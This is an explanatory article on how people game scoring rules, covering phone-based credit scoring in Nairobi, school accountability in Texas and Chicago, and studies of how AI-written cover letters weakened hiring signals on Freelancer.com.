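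The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that they had a particular trait, such as a high income. One group faced a standard rule, fitted to behaviour from before anyone had a reason to game. Another faced a rule that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate, which the researchers had measured. To guess income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text, because richer people called more and texted less. The second rule added 0.54 cents per outgoing call but deducted only 0.11 cents per outgoing text, and it made a similar deduction for texts in the evening.

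Some participants saw the exact rule they faced and others did not. The table shows the typical error in the payment, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Rule that allows for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule made its errors 23 per cent larger. When both rules were public, the one that accounted for manipulation had errors 13 per cent smaller than the standard rule. Its errors were only 8 per cent larger than those of the standard rule kept secret. A lender that has to explain its decisions could therefore avoid most of the increase in error by planning for manipulation.

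However, the average payment was only about $3, so neither rule was accurate. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income to begin with. The comparison of published rules also rests on fewer than 500 weekly observations. Participants who saw the income rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts a week, as the rule encouraged, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

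This experiment cannot distinguish gaming from improvement, because participants had no way to improve. Björkegren and colleagues took each participant's income from a survey at enrolment, and making more calls for a week would not have changed it. Their model also excludes behaviour that raises quality, and they give studying for an exam as an example. The experiment does show how much harder one feature can be to fake than another.

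Lying can take even less effort. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and others in Indonesia, where the government uses household surveys to decide who is poor enough for help. After a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people were 16 per cent less likely to admit owning one in a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility formula for social programmes, and the resulting manipulation was worth about 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

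### Do cheap substitutes explain the differences?

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts that people will improve only if no mix of other activities produces the same features with less effort. The field studies mostly fit that prediction:

| Setting | Easiest alternative to improving | What happened to unrewarded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago schools | Drilling the most common types of question | No extra gain on the state test, small gains in science and social studies |
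| Texas, risk of the lowest rating | Exempting students, but too many would have failed | More college and higher earnings |
| Texas, close to a high rating | Exempting a few students | Less college and lower earnings |
| South Carolina, low ratings | Exempting students, which the state restricted | Fewer arrests, less use of welfare by women |
| Student loans | Few, since on-time payment is itself the feature | Not measured |
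| Laundry | Calling in sick instead of arriving late | Lower productivity |
| Nairobi phones | Sending or withholding texts | Not measured |

The contrast within Texas is the best evidence, because the same rule in the same state led to improvement where exemptions could help a school only a little and to gaming where they could help a lot. Chicago fits this pattern less well. Its weakest schools, like those in Texas, had too many failing students to exempt, yet they made no clear gain on the state test. Their scores did hold steady, while scores at Chicago's strongest schools fell by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations relative to trend. Chicago's teachers also had another substitute for improvement, concentrating on basic arithmetic, which works just as well in a school full of weak students.

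Chicago's students may also have benefited in ways that a second test could not detect. In Texas, the gains in degrees and earnings nearly disappear once the researchers control for the extra mathematics courses students took, and a short multiple-choice test might have missed much of what those courses taught. A poor result on a single unrewarded outcome is therefore weaker evidence of gaming than a good result is of improvement.

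Researchers identified most of these substitutes after seeing the results, when it is easy to find a pattern. A fairer test of the theory would first measure how hard each response is and then predict what people will do, as Björkegren and colleagues did with phones. Even rough estimates of difficulty may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. These people underestimated how hard gaming was, but the difficulty implied by their guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty.

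## What happened to cover letters when AI made them cheap to write?

In most of the field studies so far, the rewards changed while each response stayed about as hard as before. The reverse happened for job applicants after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They could produce a letter tailored to a particular job in seconds, but the job was worth no more to them than before.

A tailored letter can help an employer because the applicant has to read the advertisement and think about it before writing. If people who make that effort also tend to do the job well, the letter is a useful signal, like schooling in Spence's model, even though writing it doesn't make anyone a better worker.

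*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this idea with records from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications for them.

The researchers measured tailoring by having a language model answer nine questions about each letter. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job, and these counted double. The other four covered general matters such as grammar and relevant experience. A letter that nearly copied another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. Scores ran from 0 to 18, and in a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The researchers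 measured effort as the time between a worker first opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of five-star completion with a letter one standard deviation better | 5.2 points | None |
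| Extra chance of five-star completion when a worker spends twice as long applying | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |

Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for tailoring but not detectably more for general writing quality. That fits the signalling explanation, because a worker can send one polished letter to every employer but has to tailor each letter separately. When the same worker spent twice as long on an application, the letter scored about 0.43 points higher.

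The last row of the table shows that effort predicted good work almost as well in 2024 as before, but employers could no longer judge effort from the letter. In April 2023 Freelancer.com had introduced an AI tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. Letters written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that took twice as long scored about 0.24 points lower, perhaps because workers edited out some of the draft's references to the job. Among letters written without it, those that took twice as long scored about 0.35 points higher. Employers could not see which workers had used the tool. The researchers could, but they did not know who had used ChatGPT elsewhere.

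Other changes might explain part of the fall in what employers would pay. The average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29, so employers may have read each one less carefully. But the timing suggests that AI was a cause. Before ChatGPT, a letter scoring three points higher raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 per cent. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and dropped to about 10 per cent after the platform introduced its own tool.

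### Galdin and Silbert's estimate of who loses

These measurements do not show whether employers ended up choosing worse workers. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which a worker chooses a price *b* and an effort *e* to maximise

*P*(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *e*²/(2exp(*a*)).

Here *P* is the chance of getting the job, *c* is the worker's cost of doing the job, and *a* is the worker's ability. More able workers find it easier to put effort into applications, which is Spence's single-crossing condition.

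The researchers estimate workers' ability from the prices, time and hiring they observe. Suppose two workers would each make a profit of $50 from a job, and another minute on the application would raise either one's chance of getting it by 0.2 percentage points. That minute is worth 10 cents to each. If one stops after two minutes and the other after one, then under the model, effort costs the first worker half as much.

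Galdin and Silbert then used the model to predict what would happen if letters took no effort to write and revealed nothing. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Other information would not help employers much, because reputation, country and time of application account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. More able workers also tend to have slightly higher costs, which makes it harder for them to compete on price.

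In this prediction, average wages fall by 5 per cent. Workers as a group lose 4 per cent of their net gains from the market, even counting the time they save on letters. Employers gain slightly because they pay less for the weaker workers they hire, and the total gain to both sides falls by only 1 per cent. Losing the signal therefore affects who gets the jobs much more than it affects the total value of the market.

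These figures are based on data from before ChatGPT. They describe a market where letters are useless, and Freelancer.com had not reached that point by 2024. They also depend on what the model counts as ability. Nobody tested these workers' coding, and a worker with more free time might spend longer on applications without being better at the job. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports the researchers' interpretation, but only for workers who were hired.

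### A writing tool for some workers

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the platform's tool more closely. The tool became available on 19 April 2023 to workers on membership plans costing at least $8.95 a month. The data cover 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023.

The researchers measured tailoring by how many words a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how letters changed among workers who got the tool and among those who did not, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and the two groups may have responded to it differently. The researchers assumed that any such difference had stabilized by the time the tool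 appeared.

Access to the AI tool increased the tailoring of cover letters by 0.16 standard deviations. Many workers with access rarely used it, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written less tailored letters gained more. Access may also have raised the chance of a callback, defined as a private message from the employer, by about 5 per cent, but that result did not hold in the researchers' robustness checks.

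Meanwhile, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent across the market. It weakened even for letters written without the tool:

| Type of letter | Extra callbacks per 1,000 applications for one standard deviation more tailoring |
|---|---|
| Before the tool | 5.1 |
| After, written without it | 3.3 |
| After, written with it | 1.5 |

Every employer faced the change at once, so this part of the study has no comparison group, and GPT-4 may account for some of the fall. The fall was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before (51 per cent) than among the others (28 per cent). The experienced employers may have noticed sooner that good letters had become common.

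Employers relied more on workers' records. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22 per cent stronger, but reputation did not become more important for final job offers. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly replaced letters. They found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs filled and completed.

Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that reputation reveals little about the ability that letters used to show, so employers who turned to work histories were probably still missing most of the lost information. A steady hiring rate is not enough to show that employers were still choosing well, because the model predicts a fall of only about 1.5 per cent even in the market with useless letters. Steady completion rates are better evidence, but AI may also have helped weaker workers finish their jobs.

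### Did the signal become cheap or muddled?

A signal can still work in Spence's model when it takes less effort to send. Suppose tailoring a letter takes the same effort and brings the same rewards as schooling in Spence's example, so that a standard of between 1 and 2 units separates good workers from weak ones. If AI cuts everyone's effort per unit by nine-tenths, a standard of between 10 and 20 units still separates them. But a letter can only be so closely tailored to a short job post. If the limit is 3 units, every worker will find the best possible letter worth writing, and the employer can't tell them apart. The signal also fails if AI makes a good letter equally easy for everyone to write.

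Under either explanation, letters should become more alike. On Freelancer.com they became more varied, which better fits Frankel and Kartik's account of muddled information. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are careful and write letters scoring 12, while the other 80 are careless and write letters scoring 4. AI then lets some of the careless applicants score 12 as well.

| Careless applicants who use AI | Letters scoring 12 | Share of those from careful applicants | Standard deviation of scores |
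|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% | 3.2 |
| Half | 60 | 33% | 3.9 |
| All | 100 | 20% | 0 |

When half of the careless applicants use AI, scores are more spread out than before, but the employer learns much less from them. Careful applicants who still write their own letters suffer too, as they did on Freelancer.com. Once all of the careless applicants use AI, every letter looks the same and the employer has to guess who is careful.

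Unequal access to the platform's tool can explain only part of this, because workers with access sent 85 per cent of applications. About 47 per cent of these workers used the tool for fewer than a tenth of their applications, and 26 per cent used it for more than nine-tenths. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, these differences in use are differences in gaming ability.

Whether AI muddles letters also depends on whom it helps most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a letter's quality as the sum of the applicant's expertise, effort, luck and any boost from AI. Everyone makes the same effort in equilibrium, so effort doesn't affect how well letters separate applicants. If expertise, luck and the AI boost all have a variance of 1, their model implies the following:

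| | Share of variation in expertise that letters explain |
|---|---|
| No AI | 50% |
| AI helps non-experts more (correlation with expertise −0.5) | 13% |
| AI helps everyone equally on average (correlation 0) | 33% |
| AI helps experts more (correlation 0.5) | 56% |

With these numbers, AI makes letters more informative only if the correlation is above about 0.37. A small advantage for experts is not enough, because differences in the boost also add noise.

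Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in a 2023 online experiment. They asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Evaluators with relevant experience, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, judged how likely each writer was to be an expert.

ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent on most measures. It also reduced the variance of their ratings by about 9 per cent, which fits the last row of the example above, because every writer could use ChatGPT. The typical squared error rose by about 19 per cent for writers from English-speaking countries. It fell by about 16 per cent for writers from other countries, apparently because experts there knew enough of their field's vocabulary to get more out of ChatGPT. However, evaluators' uncertainty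 did not clearly differ between the two groups, so the evidence that AI can improve screening is weaker than the evidence that AI can harm it.

### Do employers want people who are good with AI?

The experiment assumes that employers want experts in the field rather than people who are good at using AI. If employers also value skill with AI, a letter written with it could be informative. In Frankel and Kartik's model, an employer that values gaming ability enough should even encourage gaming.

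*What AI Skills Do Managers Actually Look for on a Resume?* (Elliot, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 78 per cent called proficiency with AI tools at least somewhat important, but only 19 per cent called it very important. The survey doesn't show whom these managers hire, or whether the people they hire do better work.

Even an employer that wants AI skill learns little about it from a letter that takes one click to write. Applicants sent more than three-quarters of the letters from Freelancer.com's tool within a minute of clicking. If writing a good letter had shown an ability to use AI that also helped with coding, good letters should still have predicted five-star work in 2024, but they did not.

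How carefully workers use the tool may be more revealing. Cui and colleagues found that workers who had written more tailored letters in the past spent longer editing the AI's drafts. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, where the average chance was 0.44 per cent. The extra editing may not have caused this, since workers may take more trouble over jobs that suit them. But if the editing did help, employers were responding to something in the letters that a measure of shared words does not capture.

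A trial could separate AI skill that is useful at work from skill that only helps people get hired. Ali et al. (2026) registered such a trial, *AI Integration in Hiring*, in August. It trains some applicants to use AI before they apply, then measures their success in recruitment and their performance at work. If the training improves only their success in recruitment, it is teaching them to game the process, but if it also improves their work, employers have reason to look for AI skill. Employers would probably learn more about that skill by setting a realistic task and letting applicants use AI openly than by reading cover letters that may or may not have been written with AI.

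### Would the same happen in other hiring?

The two Freelancer.com studies use different measures of tailoring, but they cover the same platform and partly the same months, so their agreement is weak evidence about other employers. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the tool's launch. Both datasets end by July 2024, and AI tools have improved a great deal since.

Letters on Freelancer.com took a minute or two to write even before ChatGPT. A cover letter for a permanent job may take an evening, so AI could remove a much larger difference in effort. But an employer filling a permanent job will usually interview people and may test them, so the letter matters less to the final choice. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators said they would pay about $2 more per applicant for better information, such as a background check, when ChatGPT was available. An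 employer with a large recruitment budget can buy such information more easily than someone hiring a freelancer for a $100 job.

AI could also change the number of applications more elsewhere, because Freelancer.com limits how many jobs a worker can apply for each month. The limit is 6 on the free plan and 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the AI tool. Without a limit, applicants can send far more letters, and employers may stop reading most of them.

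People without a work record have the most to lose when employers stop trusting cover letters. A freelancer can still stand out with good reviews, but a school-leaver looking for a first job has none. Neither study followed people without a work record, and results from a platform where most employers can check an applicant's past work are a poor guide to what will happen to first-time job seekers.
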